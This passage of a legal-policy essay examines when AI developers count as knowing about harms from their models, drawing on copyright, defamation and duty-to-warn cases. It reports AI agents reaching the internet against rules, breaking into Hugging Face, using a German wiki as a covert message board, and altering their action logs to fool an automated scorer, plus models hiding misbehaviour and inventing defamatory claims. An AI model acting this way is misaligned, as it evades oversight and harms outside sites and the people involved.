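Some of YouTube's internal emails referred to specific content. In 2005, co-founder Steve Chen asked colleagues to leave some Bud Light commercials on the site because "another week or two can't hurt". In March 2006, Jawed Karim, another co-founder, listed well-known shows that were still on YouTube and recommended removing content that was "blatantly illegal". The appeals court thought a jury could conclude from such messages that YouTube knew of specific infringements, and sent the case back. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again, finding neither knowledge of specific infringements nor willful blindness, according to midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube* (2013).

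The court's reason for demanding specific knowledge does not fully apply to AI. A host removes one clip at a time and needs to know which one, but a developer corrects a tendency in the model, so it only needs to know about that tendency. "Our model sometimes gets medicine wrong" is too vague to act on, while "Corvid 3 turns 5 milliliters into a tablespoon in about 1 of every 22 conversations" is specific enough, even if nobody can name a family that received the wrong answer. A sensible test would be whether the developer knows enough about the behavior, and when it appears, to start looking for the cause.

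### Choosing not to find out

In the leading case on willful blindness, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company called Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features of SEB's deep fryer for a version it would sell to the American company Sunbeam. The fryer it copied was made for overseas markets and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its fryer, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's.

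Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held that willful blindness could substitute for knowledge, in an opinion reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. That test was too loose, because a known risk may be small and indifference requires no action. Pentalpha met the stricter test because it kept information from its lawyer.

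Justice Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, arguing that judges should not add it to a statute that requires knowledge. He reasoned that a person can believe something is probably true and still conclude that it isn't. He also pointed out that a jury can often infer actual knowledge from the same suspicious conduct.

Under the majority's test, a developer that never built a detector for dangerous medical advice would be careless but not willfully blind. A developer that switched its detector off after the first alarming results might be willfully blind. The doctrine can therefore reach companies that deliberately avoid evidence of harm, but not the larger number that never look for it. *Viacom* limits the doctrine further for platforms. The court held that willful blindness can count as knowledge under the copyright safe harbor but can't create a general duty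 to monitor, which the statute rules out.

### When knowledge is not enough

A company can know about a harm without being liable for it. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that Twitter knew ISIS used its service and did too little about it. An appeals court let the case proceed on a theory of "generalized knowledge", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases*.

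The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in 2023. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's reasoning that aiding and abetting concerns "specific wrongful acts", so the plaintiffs had to connect Twitter to the attack, not just to ISIS. The claims also rested mainly on what Twitter had failed to do. According to the summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring a communication service to cut off customers after discovering that they were using it for illicit ends.

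Cox Communications, an internet provider, had much more specific information. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent it more than 163,000 notices identifying connections that its subscribers were allegedly using to share pirated music. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

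On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that people will use the service to infringe is not enough. Lower courts had for over 50 years treated knowledge combined with a material contribution to the infringement as enough for liability, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026).

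Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result. In their view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent, if a company goes ahead when it is substantially certain of the consequences. But Cox knew only that somebody had used a certain connection to infringe copyright, and that person might be a teenager or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. They warned that the majority had made the copyright safe harbor obsolete, since internet providers no longer faced any realistic liability. Ochoa still expects hosts to keep answering notices, because they can still be liable in ways that do not depend on intent.

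*Taamneh* and *Cox* are both about liability for helping someone else do wrong. They matter to an AI developer when a user uses its model to make a fake nude or copy a song. They are much less relevant to Nestling's wrong dose, where no user did anything wrong and the question is whether the developer's own product was safe. Neither case prevents a legislature from creating a duty. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* lost partly because they could point to no such duty, and the majority in *Cox* observed that Congress ordinarily creates liability for other people's wrongs expressly. Anyone who wants American developers to act on notices about their users should therefore probably seek a statute that imposes the duty directly, because a conditional safe harbor, as in copyright, would only protect developers from a liability that *Cox* has made much less likely.

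### Which signals should start the clock?

A developer receives many kinds of signals about its models, and some are too weak to justify changing anything but may still justify an investigation. It would therefore help to have two time limits, one for assessing a possible fault and another for correcting it. The second should start when a reasonable reviewer would accept that the fault is real.

**A flag that a person has reviewed** is the strongest signal, because somebody at the company has seen the facts. The red-flag standard suits this case well. A reviewer who misses something obvious should not protect the company, but a reasonable judgment that turns out to be wrong should not count as knowledge of the fault. The company should have to record the reviewer's reasons at the time, since everyone's judgment looks worse afterwards. (Lawsuits over flagged chats raise the same question about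 users.)

The time limit for assessment should start when an outside notice arrives, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by leaving notices unread. The notice alone should not start the time limit for correction. Feng points out in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that a notice is only an allegation and that the provider often has to establish the facts.

German law already applies a roughly similar rule to search engine autocomplete. If a suggestion violates a person's rights, the search company generally becomes responsible only once it learns of the violation. After the person notifies the company, it must check the claim and prevent such violations in future. A regional court in Kiel went further and held the operator of an automated business-information site liable for a false statement it had not known about. Feng considers this unreasonable because the operator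 would have to check every output. The ruling was still open to appeal when Feng wrote.

**A red-team result** comes from people who attack a model before release to find its faults. If they find one and the developer releases the model anyway, the developer has actual knowledge from the first day, so both clocks should start then. Every model has some known weaknesses at release, so a developer should be able to meet the duty by recording how often the fault appeared, how it responded and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's testers felt a vague unease about GPT-4o, which fell short of such a finding but should have made the company quicker to believe the first complaints.

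**An employee's awareness** is harder to rank, because it depends on the employee. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, the Second Circuit held that a host does not have red-flag knowledge merely because an employee watched some of a video containing a recognizable copyrighted song. The employee might have been checking for something else, and might not know whether the user had permission. By the same reasoning, an engineer who scrolls past a strange transcript while fixing a billing problem should not trigger the developer's duties. Those duties should begin when somebody responsible for safety, security or handling complaints learns of the behavior, or when any employee reports it internally. Without the second condition, a company could delay its duties by keeping such reports from its safety staff.

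**A model's own report of its misconduct** is useful, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that the model behaved well. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers into test questions and checked whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using them. Its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Later that year, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after each answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty. In tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases, so the share of misbehavior it failed to confess was higher.

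Both experiments used models that are now old, and there are signs that the problem has become harder. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents cheating on a test in July 2026 altered the records of their own actions so that the automatic scorer would not detect the cheating. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

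A model can also produce a false confession, especially if a user suggests it. Feng argues that only human knowledge should count, because a model can't make the legal judgment involved. That seems right for the second clock. For the first clock, a confession should count like any other serious flag, and developers can often check it easily against logs of what the model did.

**An automated flag that nobody has read** is the weakest evidence of knowledge. If every flag counted as knowledge, Anthropic would have "known" about 9.2 million possible incidents after the first pass of its transcript search. A developer could also avoid such a rule by making its detectors less sensitive or removing them. Still, a company should not be able to avoid responsibility by leaving its most serious flags unread. A flag in the highest category could count as read once a reasonable company would have read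 it. This would be a limited form of constructive knowledge, covering only information the company already holds.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This date comes from OpenAI's technical report and Forlini.

| Date | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team saw examples of both |
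| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Leaders of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages |
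| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | OpenAI wanted to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another internal alert | Staff began to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face | OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | |

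If only actual knowledge of the breach counts, OpenAI's duty to warn began on July 20 and the company met it the same day, so it would have no violation in one of the most serious incidents of the year. If a reviewed flag counts, its duty to assess began on June 27, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

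An earlier start might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI acted on July 5. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to the software's maker, then restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI had treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software and fixed it within two days. If it had described the problem as "our agents keep working around their restrictions", that fix would plainly have been incomplete. A duty to act on knowledge therefore depends heavily on how the company describes what it knows, and a company will usually prefer the narrower description.

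The knowledge was also scattered. One team saw the messages in May, the on-call staff saw them in June, and the people leading the response in July did not understand what the messages meant. If a company knows only what its senior staff know, its duties start later when internal communication is poor. A better rule would count everything that teams with a monitoring or response role have learned, taken together.

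A chronology written afterwards picks out the alerts that turned out to matter, and the on-call staff may have correctly dismissed many others that looked similar. Their decision on June 27 is therefore weaker evidence of a failure than the decision to resume testing on July 7, when responders had already found a serious compromise.

### Who knew about DseWiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months in 2026 and made more than 15,000 edits. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who documented the episode, took this as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

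OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, so it is unclear whether the report met any legal deadline.

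If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI met even the narrowest standard, because people there had actual knowledge of a specific event on a specific website. They may also have corrected the problem, since the edits stopped. But OpenAI apparently failed to warn the people who ran the site, and a broader definition of knowledge would not have changed that. A requirement to record when it learned of the incident would have made a difference, because nobody outside the company can now establish the date.

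The wiki's moderators could also have settled the date themselves. About half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, but the moderators could at least see from it where to send a question, a lead the Philadelphia police never had. An email to OpenAI in June would have started the assessment period, regardless of what its employees already knew.

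### Why a company might prefer not to look

If a duty applies only to what a company knows, the company has an incentive not to find out, because it can avoid the duty that way.

Suppose a search for faults costs *M* and finds one with probability *q*, and fixing it costs *F*. If the company does not search, outsiders report the fault with probability *n*, in which case the company has to fix it. This leaves out the harm to users, which the company does not pay for under this rule.

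A company that looks can expect to pay *M* + *qF*. A company that waits can expect to pay *nF*. It therefore looks only if

*M* + *qF* < *nF*, or equivalently *n* > *q* + *M*/*F*.

Suppose a company can search for a fault for $200,000, with a 60% chance of finding it. The fix costs $2 million, and outsiders have a 10% chance of reporting the fault. Searching then costs $1.4 million on average, while waiting costs $200,000. The company would search only if outsiders had more than a 70% chance of reporting the fault, or more than 60% if the search were free. A better search gives the company even less reason to look, because it is more likely to find something the company must pay to fix.

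This calculation understates the cost of searching because it assumes that if the company searches and finds nothing, outsiders won't report the fault either. If they still might, searching costs *M* + *qF* + (1 − *q*)*nF*, which is always more than *nF*, so a company that cared only about this rule would never search.

In 2005, when one of YouTube's founders worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, his co-founder Chen replied that at worst CNN's lawyers would send a letter a couple of weeks later, and YouTube would then take the clip down. Looking for infringement carried its own risk. Karim, also a founder, later searched for infringing shows, and his report listing them became some of the best evidence against the company.

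Yet companies do look, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts shows. They worry about their reputations, their customers and the people their products might hurt, and Karim himself recommended removing illegal clips partly because they would attract criticism. The algebra can include these concerns. Let *L* be the extra cost to the company when outsiders find the fault first, including lost customers, penalties and damages. Waiting now costs *n*(*F* + *L*), and looking costs *M* + *qF* + (1 − *q*)*n*(*F* + *L*). Looking is cheaper when

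*M*/*q* + *F* < *n*(*F* + *L*).

With the same figures as before, *L* must exceed about $21.3 million. If outsiders had a 50% chance of reporting the fault instead of 10%, *L* would only have to exceed about $2.7 million. Good reporting channels therefore bring in notices and also give the company more reason to search, because it can no longer count on nobody noticing the fault.

### Making it worthwhile to look

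The most direct reply is constructive knowledge, which would make a developer liable for faults that a reasonable search would have found. Ignorance would then no longer protect the developer, and *L* would go up. Since 1982, American trademark law has similarly held a supplier liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark, although Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* has undermined this rule.

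Constructive knowledge is prone to hindsight bias. A court decides what a reasonable search would have found when the fault is already known, and by then a single bad answer among millions can look easy to find. Feng proposes a narrower version for harm to reputation and copyright. The knowledge standard would include a duty to acquire knowledge, but only where the illegality is clearly apparent from the facts, and the duty would grow with the provider's control over the outputs.

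Feng would exempt developers that supply models to other businesses or publish them openly, even after they receive a notice, because their business customers decide how to use the models. This exemption makes some sense when a model's output copies a cartoon character. It would work badly for a dangerous tendency that comes from training, because Nestling can filter Corvid 3's answers but only the model's developer can retrain it.

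A legislature could instead require developers to monitor their models. A developer would then have to pay *M* regardless of what it expected to find. Both the US copyright safe harbor and the Digital Services Act reject such a general duty for platforms, partly because somebody would have to inspect everything users post. This objection is weaker for AI, because a developer can learn a lot by testing its own model without reading anyone's conversations. But a developer that doesn't want to find problems could run a cheap, weak search and still technically comply. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify what to test and how thoroughly, and the tests would soon be out of date.

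A lighter approach is to require monitoring only for risky uses. Feng describes a Chinese case about a site where users could train and share add-ons that made an image generator draw particular characters, including the superhero Ultraman. The court held that this service raised the risk of infringement enough that the company could be liable even without a notice. A medical chatbot or an agent with internet access could justify stricter treatment for similar reasons.

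The law could also protect companies that investigate in good faith, as the Digital Services Act does for platforms. Feng recommends the same for AI providers, so that a company with filters and monitoring is not worse off than one without them.

Protection alone would not make a search worthwhile, though, because the main cost in the calculation above is fixing what the company finds, and no sensible law would excuse it from that. Protection can only prevent further costs, such as penalties for the period before the company knew of a fault. It should therefore cover that period, and end if the company learns of the fault and does nothing. Under such a rule, Karim's list would have helped YouTube if the company had promptly removed the clips, and counted against it if the company had left them up.

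## What have courts said about AI developers who were warned?

Courts have said little so far, because most of the cases have settled or have not reached trial. The clearest rulings are in defamation, where a warning can decide the outcome. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A developer can easily deny this if nobody has told it about the error, but less easily once it has received a letter explaining exactly what the chatbot is getting wrong.

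### Walters sent no warning

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT described a second, nonexistent lawsuit that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters sued OpenAI the next month without first asking for a correction.

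Walters therefore could not argue that OpenAI had ignored a complaint. Instead, his lawyer argued in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that it was enough for OpenAI to know in general that ChatGPT invents things. The company constantly warned users about this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth did. The brief compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway.

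In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or malicious, and that he had admitted suffering no damage. She reasoned that if knowing a chatbot makes mistakes were enough for liability, nobody could operate one, however careful they were. *Viacom* similarly distinguished knowing that a site contains infringing clips from knowing about a particular clip.

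Walters could not recover punitive damages because he had never requested a correction or retraction, ABA Journal reports. The judge gave weight to expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Eric Goldman's blog points out a weakness in measuring OpenAI against industry practice. The company is so large that it more or less sets that practice, so it will usually meet the standard.

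### Starbuck warned Meta the same day

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, warned Meta, whereas Walters had not warned OpenAI. The account below comes from Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), and no court has ruled on whether it is accurate.

On August 5, 2024, Starbuck learned that Meta's chatbot was linking him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He was at home in Tennessee during the riot. He tagged Meta's executives in a post that same August day, and his lawyer sent the company's chief legal officer a letter that included screenshots, explained what was false, and requested an answer within three days.

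Meta's outside lawyer replied on the third day that an investigation was under way. The next day, Meta told Starbuck's lawyer in an email from a Facebook support address that it did not see how it could be responsible, and suggested contacting "the party responsible for posting the content". Nobody had posted the content, so a person or automated system had apparently handled a complaint about Meta's own model as if it were about a user's post.

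Eighteen days after the letter, on August 23, Meta's lawyer said that the company had made "enhancements" to stop inaccurate answers about Starbuck and considered the matter closed. In December the chatbot repeated the story to a relative and a colleague of his. By April 2025 it refused to answer written questions that named him. But when he asked who had persuaded several companies to change their diversity policies, the chatbot named him, and in its next answer it connected him with the riot. A voice version in Meta's apps said that he had pleaded guilty to a crime and that the authorities should consider taking away his children.

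If the account is accurate, Meta acted on the notice but did not fix the problem. Its name filter worked much like ChatGPT's block on the name "Brian Hood", and it did not cover the voice product. On August 23, Meta would have satisfied a duty that required only a response within a set time. To address what happened afterward, a rule would have to require developers to test with indirect questions and in every product that uses the model.

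Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, and the case settled that August. *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* (Duffy) reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and that Meta would not discuss any payment. Their joint statement credited Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy. No judge decided whether Meta had done enough, and few people defamed by a chatbot could expect a settlement that includes an advisory role.

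### The notices to Google

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* has produced the most important ruling on warnings so far. According to Adams (2026), Starbuck alleges that he first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between August 14 and October 17, including claims that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg.

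Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone misled by the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied the request on July 24, 2026.

Judge Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 statements, that they had reached the people responsible for the AI's answers, and that those people had done nothing although they could have. If Starbuck proves this, it would be evidence of actual malice. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because nobody had warned OpenAI before ChatGPT produced its answer about Walters.

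Google objected that the letters went to its lawyers, not its engineers. The objection has some force, because a plaintiff suing an organization must prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the statement. But the judge reasoned that building and managing the AI is a team effort, and would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing it. A company should not be able to rely on its lawyers' failure to pass on the complaints they receive.

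The ruling is weaker than it may look. A Delaware plaintiff only has to describe a claim that could conceivably succeed, which is a lower standard than in federal court. The judge had not seen the letters. She also let Starbuck rely, for now, on output in which Google's AI "admitted" that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had engineered it to damage him. Chatbots readily invent such confessions, and Starbuck himself alleges that this one fabricates information.

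Discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, should show what the letters said. Their contents matter because the alleged statements vary so much. If Starbuck told Google about the Capitol riot claim and its AI then invented a shooting, Google knew that its AI was inventing crimes about him, but did not know about the shooting claim in advance. In defamation cases, courts consider each statement separately, which suits newspapers better than AI models.

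Other plaintiffs may find it easier to prove harm. A Minnesota company, LTL LED, says customers canceled contracts after a Google tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

### Does Section 230 protect a model's own words?

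Section 230 probably does not protect a developer when its model makes something up. It covers only information from "another" content provider, and a content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A developer whose model invents a criminal record seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though the Court did not decide the point.

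The best argument for section 230 immunity is that a model draws on text other people wrote and responds to a user's request. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, as a search engine might, but much less plausible in Starbuck's case, because he alleges that Google's AI invented sources as well as claims about him. Google did not include section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing his case, which is some evidence that its lawyers thought the argument was weak.

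In *Bouck*, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the AI tools a social media company offers its users can make the company a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that its decision does not bind other courts.

If section 230 does not apply, neither does *Zeran*, and a developer that ignores a notice has no special immunity. But the person who sent the notice still needs a valid claim. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a December ruling in which a New York federal court dismissed claims that a platform's design was addictive, because state law required a physical injury.

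### Flagged conversations

In the injury cases, the warning often came from the developer's own software. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. They also allege that OpenAI used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this resembles the experiment on X, where copyright complaints worked and complaints about nudity did not.

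OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still say something dangerous.

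The Raines' claim does not depend heavily on whether anyone at OpenAI read the flags, because software that can score a message within moments can also end the conversation or show a crisis line. OpenAI needed to decide what the software should do with a high score before Adam wrote to ChatGPT. Whether it chose reasonably is a question about product design.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raines' case among them. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. A separate federal case concerning Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed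 his mother and himself, includes claims that OpenAI failed to warn of its product's dangers. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused to pause that case in favor of the state proceedings.

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The state alleges that the company exposed children to a product that it knew could encourage self-harm. Character.AI had already received detailed notice in October 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy, sued it over his death. It stopped open-ended chats for under-18s 13 months later, in November 2025. It had made smaller changes in between, and whether those were enough is part of the dispute.

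The mother's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled in January 2026 without a decision on whether the company was at fault. The judge had already allowed her to pursue product-liability claims over the app, which gave later plaintiffs a useful precedent. Kentucky's claims also remain allegations. A state suing under consumer-protection law has an advantage over a parent because it generally does not have to prove that an earlier correction would have saved a particular child. Other states are trying similar suits. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

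### A stalker's account

One suit against OpenAI involves both an internal flag and a notice from outside. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says ChatGPT encouraged a man to threaten her life and helped him produce false reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

According to the complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI's safety system flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, a safety team member reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, decided the suspension was a mistake, and restored the account. Doe later sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and she says it took no action. Police arrested the man in January 2026. He faced four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats, but was found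 incompetent to stand trial and later released from a mental health facility because of a procedural failure.

A judge has ordered the account to stay blocked. That protects Doe for now and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

If the complaint is right, this is a stronger case of knowledge than Raine's, because an employee saw the evidence. The reviewer may have been checking only whether the man planned to use a weapon of mass destruction, and may have rightly concluded that he did not. A careful reviewer should still have noticed a list of targets. Doe's notice then gave OpenAI a second chance, with information it could not have gotten from the chats alone: one of the people named in them was frightened and said the accusations were false.

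### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI faced a similar decision in June 2025, when it banned a British Columbia user's account over conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

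On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at its secondary school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

Nobody knows whether an earlier call to the police would have prevented the killings. Officers had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to look into the case again, or they might just have added it to an existing file. Banning the account did not protect people in the town, because the danger to them did not come from ChatGPT's answers alone.

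Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. The company then relaxed its standard for referring users to the police, which no longer requires conversations to reveal a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported this account under the new standard. It also agreed to set up a direct contact with the RCMP and to get better at detecting banned users who return. OpenAI made these changes voluntarily under pressure from Ottawa, and a voluntary policy is easier to reverse than a statute. Families of the victims have since sued OpenAI.

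### Should a developer have a therapist's duty to warn?

The nearest legal precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

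People ordinarily have no duty to control a stranger or to warn the stranger's potential victims. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates an exception. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim, which may mean warning them or calling the police. California later narrowed the rule by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and other states' rules vary.

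The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued for extending this duty to AI companies. The comparison has strengths, since people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and the company has a complete record of what they wrote and may be the only one that knows about it. A company that pays staff to review violent conversations has also accepted part of the role.

A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

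A chatbot developer deals with far more people than the therapist in *Tarasoff* did. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, would flag about 10,000 harmless people. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. Human reviewers could clear most of the flagged novelists and angry teenagers, but unlike a therapist, they have never met the person and cannot ask follow-up questions. Some mistakes would send armed police to the home of someone who was mentally ill but no danger to anyone else.

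Privacy is the other serious objection. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop describing violent or suicidal thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to get help. Therapists raised the same worry about *Tarasoff*, and their profession survived the ruling, but therapists do not scan every patient's speech with software.

A narrow version of the duty would address much of this. It could require the company to tell the police or the intended victim only after a trained person has found a serious threat in the conversations. Doe's case might qualify, because the chats named people. Tumbler Ridge might not have qualified under a rule like California's if the conversations identified no victim. A broader rule would have covered the attacker, but also many people who would never have hurt anybody.

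### A dangerous user is a different problem

Lawsuits tend to mix complaints about serving a particular user with complaints about the model's behavior. Doe, for example, complains both that OpenAI kept serving a dangerous man and that ChatGPT encouraged him. The complaint about serving him would stand even if every answer had been harmless, and the complaint about encouragement doesn't depend on who he was, because the same model might encourage someone else.

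A developer can test a complaint about its model by asking the model the same question several hundred times. But it can only predict, from what a user typed, whether that person will commit a murder, and it cannot be certain until it is too late to warn anyone.

Mistakes also affect different people. If Nestling's developer wrongly blocks an answer about medicine, some parents lose a useful feature for a while. If OpenAI wrongly reports a user, one person suffers all the consequences and may never learn why the police came. A developer should therefore need stronger evidence to report a user than to investigate its own model, even when the possible harm is greater.

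The remedies for a model's dangerous behavior hardly overlap with those for a user's. Retraining ChatGPT would not have protected the people of Tumbler Ridge from someone who had already decided to attack them. Calling the RCMP would have left ChatGPT talking about violence with other users in the same way. A law that required developers to "act on dangerous behavior" without specifying whose behavior would encourage them to ban a few accounts and leave the model unchanged.

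### Products already in use

Product law offers a closer precedent than *Tarasoff* for a dangerous AI model. In 1953 General Motors sold some Buicks with a faulty seal that could make the brakes fail. When it found out, it told its dealers to repair any of the cars that came in but did not tell the owners. A mechanic who forgot that one car had no brakes drove it into a colleague, Comstock, and crushed his leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that learns of such a hidden danger soon after selling a product must warn the people who use it.

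Many American states now recognize some duty to warn after a sale. An influential summary of the law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, would hold a seller liable if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. It lists four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk;
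- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
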